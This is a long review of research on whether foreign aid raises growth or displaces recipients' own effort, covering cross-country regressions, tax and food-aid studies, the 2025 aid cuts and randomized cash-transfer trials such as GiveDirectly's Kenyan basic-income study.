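Craig Burnside and David Dollar suspected that aid worked in some countries and failed in others. Burnside and Dollar (2000), in *Aid, policies, and growth*, studied developing countries in six four-year periods from 1970 to 1993. They gave each country a policy score that combined its budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. Aid had no clear effect on its own, so they added a term that multiplied aid by the policy score. With five extreme observations left out, their result was roughly:

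Extra annual growth from one more point of aid = −0.02 + 0.19 × policy score

A point of aid is aid worth 1% of the country's national income, and growth is measured per person, in percentage points. The 0.19 figure was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large.

In *Can Foreign Aid Buy Growth?*, Easterly traces this result through World Bank and British government documents to the press, and to President George W. Bush's announcement in March 2002 of $5 billion more in American aid for well-governed countries. The administration chose 16 indicators to decide which countries qualified, and three were versions of Burnside and Dollar's policy measures.

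Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003), in *New Data, New Doubts*, repeated the calculation with the same equation, but filled in missing data and extended the period to 1997, which increased the number of observations from 270 to 345. Their result was 0.20 − 0.15 × policy score. The table shows what each version implies.

| Policy score | Extra growth per point of aid, original data | Extra growth per point of aid, extended data |
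|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.55 | −0.25 |

The extended data show that the original pattern was fragile. They don't show that aid harms well-run countries, because neither 0.20 nor −0.15 was statistically significant. When the three researchers used the original countries and years, they again found a positive policy effect, and at 0.34 it was even larger. They said they were not arguing that aid is ineffective.

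Burnside and Dollar (2004) replied in a paper also titled *Aid, Policies, and Growth*. They traced the change to eight added countries, which supplied about 25 observations for the original period. Jordan and Papua New Guinea, for instance, had grown surprisingly poorly in years when they had fairly good policies and plenty of aid. They also sorted the new data into groups. Countries with good policies and a lot of aid grew 0.66 percentage points a year faster than those with good policies and less aid, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Burnside and Dollar still believed that policy matters, partly because of case studies.

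Easterly had also tried other reasonable definitions of aid and good policy on the original data, and the effect lost its significance. It disappeared again when he averaged over 12 or 24 years, although a longer period should give good policies more time to make aid effective. A later retest, *Aid, Policies, and Growth: Why So Much Confusion*, extended the data to cover 1962 to 2013. It found weak evidence that aid helps where policies are good. Its estimates for the years after 1990 imply that aid can reduce growth whatever the policies, and its results depend heavily on which countries and years it includes.

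### Colonial ties, delays and an income threshold

Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian's *Aid and Growth* (2005, final version 2008) begins with simple comparisons over periods of ten to forty years. In three of the four periods, countries that received an extra point of aid grew about 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly. Rajan and Subramanian warn that these figures don't show causation, since donors may be responding to suffering.

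Rajan and Subramanian based their instrument on donors' reasons for giving that have little to do with a recipient's economy. Donors favour their former colonies and countries that share their language, and they give more to countries that are small relative to them, where they expect more influence. Britain is therefore likely to be more willing to help Uganda than Senegal, where France already has a strong presence. Rajan and Subramanian predicted each country's aid from such facts alone and tested whether the predicted aid was associated with growth.

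The negative effect mostly went away. Aid had no significant effect in three of the four periods. It had a significant negative effect in 1990–2000, but their instrument was weakest for that decade. They also tested 37 combinations of aid in one period and growth in the same or a later period, and found no significant positive effect in any of them. Neither good policy nor the type of aid made a difference. They allow that even well-spent aid might raise growth too little to be distinguished from noise.

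Their instrument is open to question because French rule may have left behind laws and schools that still affect growth, and a country's population may affect growth in ways unconnected with aid. When they added the colonial variables directly to the growth equation, the results changed little.

Michael Clemens and colleagues (2012), in *Counting Chickens When They Hatch*, thought that researchers often looked for aid's effect on growth at the wrong time. A road built with this year's aid may carry its first lorry in three years, and a vaccinated baby won't start work for about two decades. They compared aid in one period with growth in the next, and studied changes within each country. They used no instrumental variable because they thought nobody had found a convincing one. According to *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016), Clemens's team found that an extra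 point of aid was followed by a rise in growth of at most 0.2 percentage points.

Galiani's team then proposed their own instrument, which was whether a country had crossed the income line used by the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Since 1987 the fund has partly based eligibility on whether income per person is below this line, which the Bank adjusts only for inflation. The line was $580 in 1987 and $1,175 in 2010. Other donors tend to follow the fund's lead. When a country rose above the line, its total aid as a share of national income fell by about 59% on average.

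The researchers studied 35 countries that rose above the line between 1987 and 2010. They estimated that each extra point of aid added about 0.35 percentage points to annual growth. A country may cross during a brief boom, which would make the end of the boom look like the result of losing aid. The results were similar when the researchers allowed for earlier growth and when they used a smoothed version of each country's income.

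This is some of the strongest evidence that aid helps, but it comes from countries that were doing well enough to cross the line and mainly reflects short-run effects through investment. Losing aid suddenly may also do more harm than gaining the same amount does good. Tian (2025), in *Does aid induce foreign direct investment*, applied the same method to 42 countries and found that foreign companies invested less when aid fell.

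Dreher and Langlotz found no such benefit with a different instrument. Coalition governments tend to spend more on aid, so the countries these donors usually help receive more. *Causal Inference in Panel Data with a Continuous Treatment* (2025) applies a newer statistical method to their data. The estimated effect is 0.045 with a standard error of 0.057, so the true effect could well be zero.

Economists who pool the literature don't agree either. *A Meta-Analysis of Aid Effectiveness*, from a United Nations research institute, finds a positive effect that remains when newer studies are added. *Aid, Growth, and Development*, from the same institute, also finds a positive effect over the long run. Aru (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Foreign Aid on Economic Growth and Development*, reviewed about sixty years of work and found no consensus. Pooling reduces the influence of chance in any one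 study, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the studies share, such as a poor instrument.

The more careful studies mostly find either a modest benefit or no effect distinguishable from zero. There is little support for the strongest pessimistic claim, that aid leaves countries poorer than they would have been without it. Many researchers have since turned from studying whole countries to studying districts. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (2026) describes how they match project locations to local conditions, often using nighttime brightness as a sign of economic activity. That measure probably overstates the economic benefit of power lines, which increase brightness directly.

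### The Millennium Villages

The Millennium Villages Project, which Sachs helped to found, is the closest thing to a direct test of the big push. It applied his plan on a small scale, in rural sites in ten African countries, from 2005 to 2015. The project supplied fertiliser and better seed and also funded clinics, schools and water, because the theory held that poor villages needed progress in several areas at once.

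Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes complained in 2011 that the project's staff had used their own judgement, rather than random selection, to choose both the project villages and the comparison villages, and had no measurements of the comparison villages from before the project began. They compared the sites in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria with the surrounding regions, where life had also been improving, and found much smaller effects than the project's own before-and-after figures suggested. They added that their method wasn't a rigorous test either.

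The dispute intensified in 2012, when project researchers reported in *The Lancet* that child deaths in the villages were falling three times as fast as in their countries as a whole. Critics found an error in the national figures, and the researchers withdrew the comparison.

In the final evaluation, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2018, Shira Mitchell and colleagues, including Sachs, used earlier data to match the project villages with new comparison villages. The project villages did better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with the largest gains in farming and health, and met about a third of the project's targets. Families owned more, but the researchers found no significant effect on poverty measured by consumption. Matching villages after the event is better than relying on staff judgement, but it can't rule out that the project villages had keener leaders or better land from the start.

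Edoardo Masset and colleagues studied a later site in northern Ghana, where they had surveyed comparison villages before the work began. They found mostly small improvements and no fall in monetary poverty. Neither evaluation suggests that villagers stopped trying when help arrived, and farming probably would not have improved if they had. But the villages did not escape a poverty trap during the project, and the final surveys came too early to show how they managed after it ended.

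### What growth figures can show about initiative

A country's growth is only distantly related to whether a person decides to try. Easterly describes the old theory that planners used to justify aid. In this theory, growth equals investment as a share of national income, divided by a number that reflects how well the country invests. Investment equals the country's own saving plus aid. If a country saves 8% of its income and the divisor is 4, it grows by 2% a year without aid. Aid worth 4% of income should raise investment to 12% and growth to 3%.

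If people respond to the aid by saving 4% less, growth stays at 2%, and a researcher will report that aid had no effect. The drop in saving could mean that officials relaxed and stopped collecting taxes, or equally that poor families ate better. A 1996 study by the economist Peter Boone found that aid went mostly into consumption, and Easterly remarks that this is not a bad thing when the consumers are poor. A mother who spends a gift on food instead of a sewing machine hasn't become dependent in any sense that should worry her helper.

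Aid can also fail to raise growth for reasons unrelated to effort. Edwards stresses exchange rates. In January 1972, Ghana's army overthrew a government that had devalued the currency a few weeks earlier. The new rulers reversed the devaluation, and years of inflation and shortages followed. In a regression that included Ghana, those years would count as a failure of whatever aid the country was receiving. Edwards therefore wants researchers to supplement cross-country statistics with detailed histories of single countries.

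A country can grow well while losing initiative. A donor's dam might raise output by 1% while the ministry that should be planning the next one waits for foreign engineers to return. The growth rate would not reflect this loss until the donors left.

The income threshold is the most interesting case because it shows what happens when aid shrinks. The countries in Galiani's study grew more slowly than they would have if aid had continued, which counts against the idea that cutting help makes people try harder. But the slowdown could mean either that aid had been paying for useful investment or that governments had come to rely on it and couldn't quickly replace it. The researchers found that investment fell along with aid, though the estimate is imprecise. Finding out whether governments had stopped trying would require looking at what they did with their own money, and above all at how much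 tax they collected.

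## Whether aid displaces recipients' own effort: taxes, institutions, farming and the 2025 cuts

Tax records are a better guide to a government's effort than growth rates. If aid makes governments idle, those that get more of it should collect less tax than they otherwise would. Researchers have also asked whether farmers who receive free food farm less. The sharp aid cuts that the United States and several other donors have made since January 2025, often with little warning, provide a much cruder test.

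### Why a ruler with donors might neglect taxes

A finance minister who needs another $100 million can send inspectors to the importers who support his party or ask a donor, and asking a donor is usually easier. Over time he may also come to ignore the public, as Moyo argued.

Bräutigam and Knack (2004), in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, compare aid with income from oil and minerals, which a government receives however badly it runs the country. They call a government aid-dependent if it can't carry out core functions, such as maintaining roads or delivering basic services, without foreign money and expertise. In 1999, aid was worth more than half of government spending in 17 sub-Saharan countries.

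Donors often covered whatever deficit a government ran, so each extra dollar of tax meant a dollar less in aid. This worked like a benefit with a 100% withdrawal rate.

Some of the reported damage from aid has nothing to do with idleness. Aid agencies and their foreign staff rarely paid local taxes. At one point Tanzania's government paid $100 million in wages, which it could tax, while donors spent $200 million on technical advisers, whom it could not tax. Senior officials in Ghana spent as much as 44 weeks a year on donors' inspection visits. In Kenya, one donor project hired seven economists away from the civil service at $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250.

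The lost-practice mechanism can also affect a civil service. In Mali, most donors bypassed the ministries and set up their own units to run projects, so ministry staff got less practice at running them.

### Taxes

Bräutigam and Knack compared changes in tax revenue in 24 African countries between 1982 and 1999. Each extra point of aid as a share of national income went with a fall of about a third of a point in taxes as a share of the economy. A country whose aid was worth 20% of its income rather than 10% would therefore collect about 3.4 points less tax, a substantial loss of tax effort. But if all the aid passed through its budget, the government would still have 6.6 points more to spend, and its citizens would keep the other 3.4.

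Twenty-four countries is a small sample, and the figures for Sudan look wrong. Its taxes appear to fall from 81% of its economy to 6.8%, but no government collects anything like 81%. Bräutigam and Knack also tried to rule out the possibility that weak tax collection attracts aid. They predicted each country's aid from factors such as its population, income, infant mortality and colonial history, and the result barely changed. But poor countries with high infant mortality probably struggle to collect taxes whether or not they get aid, so this method may not isolate the effect of aid.

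Sanjeev Gupta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) studied 107 developing countries from 1970 to 2000 and concluded that grants reduced tax revenue while loans, which governments have to repay, raised it. *An Aid-Institutions Paradox* (Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle, 2006), a review of research on Africa, reported the same contrast. If this contrast were right, donors who wanted governments to keep up their own tax collection should lend rather than give.

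Clist and Morrissey (2011), in *Aid and tax revenue*, extended the data to 2005 and found no reliable sign that grants or loans lowered taxes, except when they compared aid and taxes in the same year. Same-year comparisons are easy to misread. Suppose a drought reduces a country's taxes from 15% of its economy to 13%, and donors respond by raising aid from 5% to 9%. A researcher looking only at these figures would conclude that each extra point of aid lowered taxes by half a point, although the drought caused both changes. Poverty has a similar effect over longer periods, because poor countries get more grants and also have many small farmers, who are hard to tax.

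Clist and Morrissey compared tax revenue with aid from earlier years, because tax offices change slowly. They found some evidence that grants had raised revenue since the mid-1980s, perhaps because donors were paying for better tax administration.

In 2012, Dora Benedek and other IMF economists revived the pessimistic result, using data on 118 countries. Clist (2014), in *Foreign Aid And Domestic Taxation*, couldn't reproduce it with their tax data. The IMF economists had combined figures from seven sources that measured different things. The largest source covered all government revenue, including grants, so some aid was counted as tax. When a country's figures switched sources between years, its recorded revenue changed by 4.9% on average, compared with 1.3% when the source stayed the same.

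Clist analysed the sources separately, then combined two of them in a single model, and found no case in which grants significantly lowered later tax revenue. In a new, more consistent dataset, grants were again associated with lower taxes in the same year, but with a one-year lag the association was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. He also did not find the mid-1980s turning point that he and Morrissey had reported, and suspected it came partly from joining IMF figures compiled under different definitions.

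Morrissey and Torrance (2015), in *Aid and Taxation*, went further and doubted all such results, including the optimistic ones. Using the new dataset for 89 countries from 1980 to 2010, they found that total aid appeared to reduce taxes in some estimates, but not once they allowed for inflation, corruption and oil production. Grants from five or ten years earlier tended to go with higher taxes, though this wasn't reliable either. They concluded that the amount of aid has no general effect on tax collection, because its effect differs from one country to the next.

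Tax revenue can also fall because a government did what donors asked. Donors often made loans conditional on lower import tariffs, which are among the easiest taxes for a poor country to collect. A government that complied would lose revenue without making less effort, but in a cross-country comparison this could easily look like a drop in effort.

The original theory also left out the political drawbacks of taking aid. Morrissey and Torrance point out that donors take up officials' time, demand accounts and interfere in policy, while taxpayers in many poor countries have little power to do any of this. A president who dislikes donor interference may therefore prefer to tax more. Aid may not be easier to raise than taxes, as Bräutigam and Knack's argument requires it to be.

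The evidence since 2011 makes a large, general fall in tax effort unlikely, but it can't rule out a large fall in particular countries. Clist also accepts that aid might weaken the relationship between rulers and citizens over decades, even if tax revenue doesn't fall.

### Institutions

Bräutigam and Knack also studied the quality of government in 32 African countries, using ratings that a commercial service sells to foreign investors. The ratings cover corruption, the civil service and the rule of law on a combined 18-point scale. An increase in aid of 17 percentage points of national income, roughly the difference between Botswana and Tanzania, was associated with a rating one point lower. The result was borderline statistically significant, and it became somewhat stronger when they corrected for donors' choices about where to give.

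The link was clear in the 1980s but not in the 1990s. During the Cold War, donors often supported corrupt governments because they were useful allies, so the harm may have come from how donors chose recipients. But the difference between the two decades was small enough to be due to chance.

Goldsmith (2001), in *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa*, found no negative link between aid and either democracy or economic freedom, and perhaps a small positive one. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right, since a country can hold fairer elections while its civil service gets worse.

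According to *Aid, accountability and institution building in Ethiopia*, $40 billion of aid over two decades reduced destitution and made the state more competent, but it also strengthened a narrow ruling elite and weakened private business and independent civic groups. It is hard to argue that aid made the state idle, but people outside the state lost capacity and had to deal with a government that needed their support less.

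Moss and colleagues thought that large, lasting increases in aid could weaken African governments' incentive to build effective public institutions. They suggested ways to avoid this without cutting aid, including spending more on eradicating diseases, peacekeeping and debt relief. Bräutigam and Knack wrote that many countries should get more aid, and that donors should choose recipients more carefully and deliver aid differently.

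### Food aid and farming

Free food could discourage farming in two ways. A family that expects it may plant less, and a large shipment may lower the price other farmers get for their grain. Researchers have tested both effects mainly in Ethiopia, which has received food aid in most years since the famine of the 1980s.

Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005), in *Does food aid really have disincentive effects*, used survey data on rural Ethiopian households. Families that got food aid put less work and money into their farms than families that didn't, but most of this gap disappeared after the researchers accounted for differences between the families, such as how much land they had and the age, sex and education of the head of the household.

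For example, in a hypothetical village, 100 families have small plots and work on them 20 hours a week, while another 100 have larger plots and work 30. Food aid goes to 80 of the families with small plots and 20 of those with larger plots, because poorer families need it more.

| | Small plot (20 hours) | Larger plot (30 hours) | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get food aid | 80 families | 20 families | 22 |
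| Get none | 20 families | 80 families | 28 |

Recipients work six hours less on average, although the aid hasn't changed anybody's hours. The difference disappears among families with plots of the same size. But the survey couldn't record everything, such as whether a family was discouraged, and a discouraged family might both work less and get more aid.

Abdulai and colleagues also found no sign that food aid reduced food production in later years across sub-Saharan Africa. National averages can hide local harm, though. *Food Aid, Agriculture and the African Farmer* reaches a mixed conclusion and warns that aid can severely discourage farmers in particular areas. A shipment that hardly affects a country's grain price may sharply lower the price in one market town if it arrives just after the harvest.

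*Food Aid and Dependency* (2005), by Erin Lentz, Christopher Barrett and John Hoddinott, defines people as dependent if they can't meet their immediate basic needs without outside help. By this definition, a family that would starve without aid is dependent, and helping it is still plainly right. Help creates a harmful kind of dependency when it meets people's needs today by reducing their ability to meet their own needs later.

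In *Food Aid Dependency in Northeastern Ethiopia* (2008), the anthropologist Peter Little looked for harmful dependency in one of the most heavily aided parts of the country and found little of it. Deliveries were too small, late and unpredictable for farmers to plan around, so they kept farming, trading and looking for paid work, and took the aid when it came.

This reflects well on the farmers, but they had good reason not to trust that help would come, so food aid offers limited evidence on whether help makes people work less. The finding also doesn't justify unreliable aid, because a family that can't count on relief may sell its ox to buy food and then be unable to plough.

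In 2005 the Ethiopian government and donors began the Productive Safety Net Programme, which was meant to replace emergency appeals with regular transfers, mostly in return for work on local projects. Daniel Gilligan, Hoddinott and Alemayehu Seyoum Taffesse evaluated it in 2009. Payments fell far short of the plan, and the programme made little difference on average. Households that also received farming support were more likely to use better techniques, borrow for productive purposes and run a small business, and the researchers saw no sign that they worked less. The programme was not unconditional help, though, and its work requirement may have kept some people busy who would otherwise have rested.

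### The cuts that began in 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump froze American foreign aid. By March his government had cancelled most of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and the agency closed in July. Britain, Germany, France and Canada also reduced their aid. HealthDay's *Slashed Foreign Aid May Cost 9.4 Million Lives by 2030, Study Says* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected that aid would fall by 9% to 17% worldwide in 2025, and by up to 28% in sub-Saharan Africa.

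American officials defended the cuts partly as a cure for dependency. A senior State Department official quoted in Kent (2026), *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, said the old system had "created a global culture of dependency" instead of helping countries help themselves. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the new approach put opportunity before dependency.

The cuts quickly closed HIV clinics in South Africa and ended medical programmes in Afghanistan, as Kent reports. *Global Health Workers Describe Impact a Year After Trump Admin Shut Down USAID* (2026), published by Truthout, which strongly opposes the cuts, adds that 2.4 million people in Yemen lost food assistance and that the US government ended 86% of its maternal and child health projects.

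A rise in deaths after a programme closes would show that the programme had been keeping people alive, not that it had made them weaker. A woman with HIV who falls ill when her pills stop has not lost any ability to look after herself, because she could never make the pills herself. To show that help had weakened people, researchers would have to find them doing worse after losing it than similar people who had never had it.

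### Forecasts of deaths

The largest figures come from models. A *Lancet* study estimated that USAID prevented 91 million deaths in the first two decades of this century. It also projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the American cuts continued, according to the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths*.

A second *Lancet* study, which the Barcelona Institute for Global Health published in February 2026, covers cuts by all donors. If aid keeps falling by 10.6% a year after 2025, the researchers project 9.4 million more deaths by 2030 than if it had stayed at its 2023 level. About 2.5 million of those deaths would be among children under five. With more severe cuts, the projection rises to 22.6 million additional deaths.

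The forecast for American cuts alone is higher than the main forecast for cuts by all donors, largely because the two make different assumptions about how deep the cuts will be. The first study assumed the cuts announced in early 2025 would last, but the American Congress has since resisted some of them. In early 2026 it was considering $9.4 billion for international health, more than double what the administration had asked for, though below the $12.4 billion of 2024 and 2025.

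Kenny and Sandefur (2025), researchers at the Center for Global Development in Washington, use American spending records to estimate the lives lost in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*. They apply estimates of the lives that aid programmes save per dollar to the fall in spending. They get between 500,000 and 1 million lives lost using money actually paid out, and between 670,000 and 1.6 million using money the government had committed.

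All these forecasts depend on estimates of how many lives aid saved in the past. The *Lancet* studies get theirs by comparing countries and years with more and less aid, so they have some of the same weaknesses as the growth studies. The forecasts also need an assumption about how far governments, charities and families will make up for the lost money. A model that assumes they'll do nothing will overstate the deaths, and it can't show whether people cope.

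### What observers have counted

Reporters have linked deaths to the USAID cuts, although Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close the agency, have both said that no such link has been made. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children who died after the funding stopped and whose parents say the loss of medical services played a part. *What to know about USAID and the deadly impacts of US foreign aid cuts*, a September 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, reports that more babies and pregnant women died in Nepal after programmes that provided nutrition and care during pregnancy ended. It also reports that children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia died after cuts to food rations and nutrition programmes.

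Cases like these can establish that the cuts killed people, but not how many. Some studies put the toll in the tens of thousands, though causes of death are difficult to pin down (Daniel, 2026, *Some studies show tens of thousands have died from USAID cuts*). That is far below the modelled estimates of half a million or more. The models may be too pessimistic, or many deaths may have gone uncounted, and nobody can yet say which matters more.

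Even where deaths have been counted, their cause can be uncertain. Truthout reports that cholera deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from 409 in 2024 to 1,888 by December 2025, after the end of American-funded water and sanitation programmes drove families in Goma to drink from Lake Kivu. But rebels captured Goma in January 2025, in the same weeks as the aid freeze. War also spreads cholera, and the national figures don't show how much the fighting and the aid cuts each contributed.

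The cuts have also made their own effects harder to measure. Many of the front-line workers who lost their jobs had been recording deaths, and the Associated Press was told that the full toll may never be known. The Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* (2026) calls for representative surveys in places that depend on emergency aid, and argues that missing evidence becomes an excuse for doing nothing. Malnutrition and untreated HIV often take years to kill, so surveys done now would still miss part of the effect.

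### The push to self-reliance

Some African leaders welcomed the shock. Uhuru Kenyatta, a former president of Kenya, told a health conference in Mombasa in January 2025 that Africans should stop crying over American money, since they pay no taxes in America, and treat the freeze as a wake-up call. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization, said in February that Africans should start to see aid as a thing of the past.

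Several governments found more money. Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the 2025 health budget. South Africa's treasury released an extra 753 million rand in July, mainly for HIV services and medical research. This replaced less than a tenth of the roughly 8 billion rand a year that the US had been giving to the country's HIV work, even though South Africa was already paying for most of its HIV programme and is much richer than most of the countries affected.

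These responses fit the idea that aid had been replacing governments' own spending. They fit equally well if governments had always wanted to spend more but could do so only by giving up something else. A better test is whether tax revenue now rises more in heavily aided countries than in similar countries that had little aid to lose. That will take several years of tax records, and a recession or a change in export prices could easily distort the result.

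The United States has also begun to attach conditions to its remaining aid, giving more of its health aid directly to governments in exchange for concessions such as access to health data. Kenya signed one of these bilateral agreements in December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. If Kenya keeps the promise, it will spend more of its own money on health, but because a donor required it.

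In *Dead Aid*, Moyo imagined African governments getting a phone call saying that aid would end permanently in five years, which would give them time to raise taxes, borrow and attract investment. In 2025, many clinics had only days' notice of the cuts.

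## Cash-transfer trials in low- and middle-income countries

Nobody can choose at random which governments get aid, but a charity can choose villages or households by lottery. Economists have run many such trials of unconditional cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, so they can see directly whether people who get money work less than similar people who don't. GiveDirectly, a charity that economists founded to send cash to poor households, provided the money in several of the best-known trials.

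### Combining 72 programmes

Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, pooled 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 countries. Every programme had a randomly chosen comparison group that got little or no cash. The researchers excluded programmes that set conditions, such as keeping children in school, and programmes that came with substantial extras, such as training. The figures below come from their April 2025 revision and are in 2010 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

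A simple average would treat all the trials as measuring the same thing, but cash may do more in a Kenyan market town than in a remote Nigerian village. Crosta's team assumed that each programme has its own true effect, that these effects are scattered around an overall average, and that each trial measures its programme's effect with some error. Their model estimates the average and the scatter together. It also moves each trial's result towards the average, and moves imprecise results furthest:

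Adjusted result = average + w × (trial's result − average), where w = scatter² ÷ (scatter² + error²)

Suppose cash transfers raise employment by 3 percentage points on average, and the true effect varies across trials with a standard deviation of 2 points. A small trial reports a rise of 8 points with a standard error of 4. Its weight, w, is 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2, so the model adjusts its result to 4 points. A large trial reports a rise of 2 points with a standard error of 1. Its w is 0.8, so the model adjusts its result only slightly, to 2.2 points.

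The method is Bayesian. The researchers begin with a loose guess, here centred on no effect, and revise it using the data. Each estimate comes with a 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true average if the model is right.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation, median total payment | +3.4 percentage points | 1.7 to 5.2 |
| Labour force participation, median monthly payment | +4.6 percentage points | 1.8 to 7.5 |
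| Weekly hours worked, median total payment | +0.3 hours | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| Monthly income, per $100 paid in total | +$1.40 | $1.00 to $1.90 |
| Monthly income, per $100 paid each month | +$22.70 | $15.40 to $30.70 |
| Psychological well-being, median total payment | +0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 to 0.2 |

In the newest version, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2026) find no evidence for "dependency" theories in which cash discourages people from earning, on average. The income figures support this most strongly because their intervals are well above zero.

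The rise in labour force participation is less certain. It comes from only 17 estimates, and two of the highest are from one Nigerian programme that paid $20 a month. After four years, the share of wives in paid work there had risen by 10.7 percentage points. To compare programmes of different sizes, the researchers scaled every effect to $100 a month, which turned this rise into one of 53 points. It is safer to conclude that cash didn't reduce work than that it increased work.

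The researchers also used each study's published averages, not data on individual households. If half the recipients expanded their farms and the other half cut back, the average could show no change. The cutbacks would still be a problem for a helper who cared about the people making them.

People did change the kind of work they did. The share working for wages fell by 11.6 percentage points and the share working for themselves rose by 14.7, mostly outside farming. In an article for Ideas for India, the researchers take this as a sign of entrepreneurship. In Malawi, where GiveDirectly has been giving adults $700 each, a 19-year-old used his money to open a village cinema. He shows Nigerian films and charges about 12 cents, according to *700 dolar nakit verip deney yaptılar, ülke bir anda değişti*, an article in the Turkish daily Sözcü. Newspapers tend to pick such people, but the pooled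 figures suggest that he isn't unusual in wanting to work for himself.

The gain in well-being is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile. It comes mostly from programmes that were still paying. The effect was close to zero once payments had stopped, or when people had received a single lump sum. We should expect this pattern if cash helps by relieving money worries that later come back. Results vary so much between programmes that the average is a poor guide to the effect in any one place.

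### A wider review, and the programmes with conditions

Leight, Hirvonen and Zafar (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Cash and Cash Plus Interventions on Livelihoods Outcomes*, reviewed 104 studies for the International Food Policy Research Institute. Their review was broader than the one by Crosta's team because it included conditional transfers, programmes that added training or livestock, and studies without random assignment. It therefore covered many of the large government programmes in Latin America.

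Cash-transfer trials in low- and middle-income countries found that each $100 transferred raised a household's monthly consumption and income by about $1.50 to $2, and that cash had no meaningful effect on labour force participation for men or women. Conditional and unconditional transfers had similar effects. Adding livelihood support, such as business training, raised the gain by another $4 to $5 a month, though some of these programmes may cost as much as they deliver.

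Leight's team also found substantial publication bias, which was as large among randomized trials as among other studies. Studies with weak or negative results are less likely to be published, so reviews tend to overestimate the gains. The true effects on income and consumption are therefore probably smaller than the estimates in either review. The direction of any bias in the findings on work is less clear, because a trial showing that cash made people idle would attract plenty of attention.

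The best-known earlier study on work, *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (2017), mostly covers conditional help. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Gabriel Kreindler and Benjamin Olken re-analysed randomized trials of seven government programmes in Mexico, Honduras, Nicaragua, Morocco, Indonesia and the Philippines, and found no systematic sign that the money reduced work. Crosta and colleagues count six of the seven as conditional, including Mexico's PROGRESA, which Easterly admired. The closest to unconditional was PAL, a Mexican food programme that didn't enforce its conditions.

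Conditional cash-transfer programmes typically required families to send their children to school or take them to clinics. Adults could stop working without losing the payment, so the trials are still a fair test of the income effect. But a child who goes to school can't help on the farm, and a parent may have to make up the lost labour. The conditions could therefore keep adults working for reasons that don't apply to unconditional grants.

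### A twelve-year promise in Kenya

Yudkowsky's slackening depends on people trusting that help will continue. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of that trust in 295 villages in two poor counties of rural Kenya, where 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the previous year. GiveDirectly paid every adult in the chosen villages and nobody in 100 comparison villages. Some villages got $0.75 a day, enough for basic food and perhaps a little more, with a promise that it would last 12 years. Some got the same amount for two years, and others got the value of two years' payments all at once.

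Payments began in the first half of 2018, and the main surveys took place between October 2019 and January 2020. By then adults in all three groups had received about the same amount, but only those in the twelve-year villages expected much more. Any difference between the twelve-year and two-year villages should therefore come from the promise of future payments.

The promise didn't make people work less. Total hours stayed about the same in all three groups, but people shifted from wage work, mostly on farms, to self-employment. The businesses that grew were mainly shops.

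| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult | Number of businesses, including farms | Their net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-year promise | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years | +14% | +52% |
| Two-year payments | 80 | $0.75 a day for 2 years | +5%, could be chance | +27%, borderline |
| Lump sum | 71 | about $500 | +20% | +65% |

Net revenue here is sales minus costs, not counting the family's own labour as a cost. The differences between the lump-sum and twelve-year villages could be due to chance. Even so, the lump sum did strikingly well. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist at Georgetown University who wasn't involved, points out in Central Florida Public Media's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) that the twelve-year payments are worth roughly ten times as much in the long run.

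Banerjee's team explain the pattern with a model in which a good business needs a large upfront investment. In one simulation, opening a shop costs $2,900 in local purchasing power and the transfers bring a household $131 a month, so a household that saved every cent would need 22 months to open one. Families with a lump sum of $3,000 can open the shop at once. Families with two years of payments would have saved enough only as the payments were ending, so they spend more on food and household goods instead. Families with twelve years of payments have reason to save because later payments will let them keep the shop stocked. If the shop costs half as much, all three groups open one.

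The savings data fit this explanation. Many Kenyans belong to savings clubs, where members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. People in the twelve-year villages paid far more into these clubs than people in the comparison villages. The researchers add that there are other possible explanations, such as a guaranteed income making people more willing to take risks, or shopkeepers expecting their neighbours to have money to spend for years.

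People who trusted that help would continue seem to have used it to plan further ahead. This is some of the best evidence against slackening, but $0.75 a day is too little to let anyone stop working, and the trial wasn't designed to detect small differences between the three groups. Most of the data are self-reported, and two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

These are the newest full results, although they come from surveys that are more than six years old. The twelve-year payments will run until 2030, so no one can know yet how those villages will manage without them.

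### Effects on neighbours

Comparing recipients with their neighbours can be misleading if the money affects the neighbours too. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro studied an earlier GiveDirectly programme in Kenya between 2011 and 2013, in which households received either $404 or $1,525 in local purchasing power. Nine months later, recipient households consumed $193 a month, about 22% more than the $158 in comparison households. But a related analysis found that people who got nothing became less satisfied with their lives when others in their village got richer.

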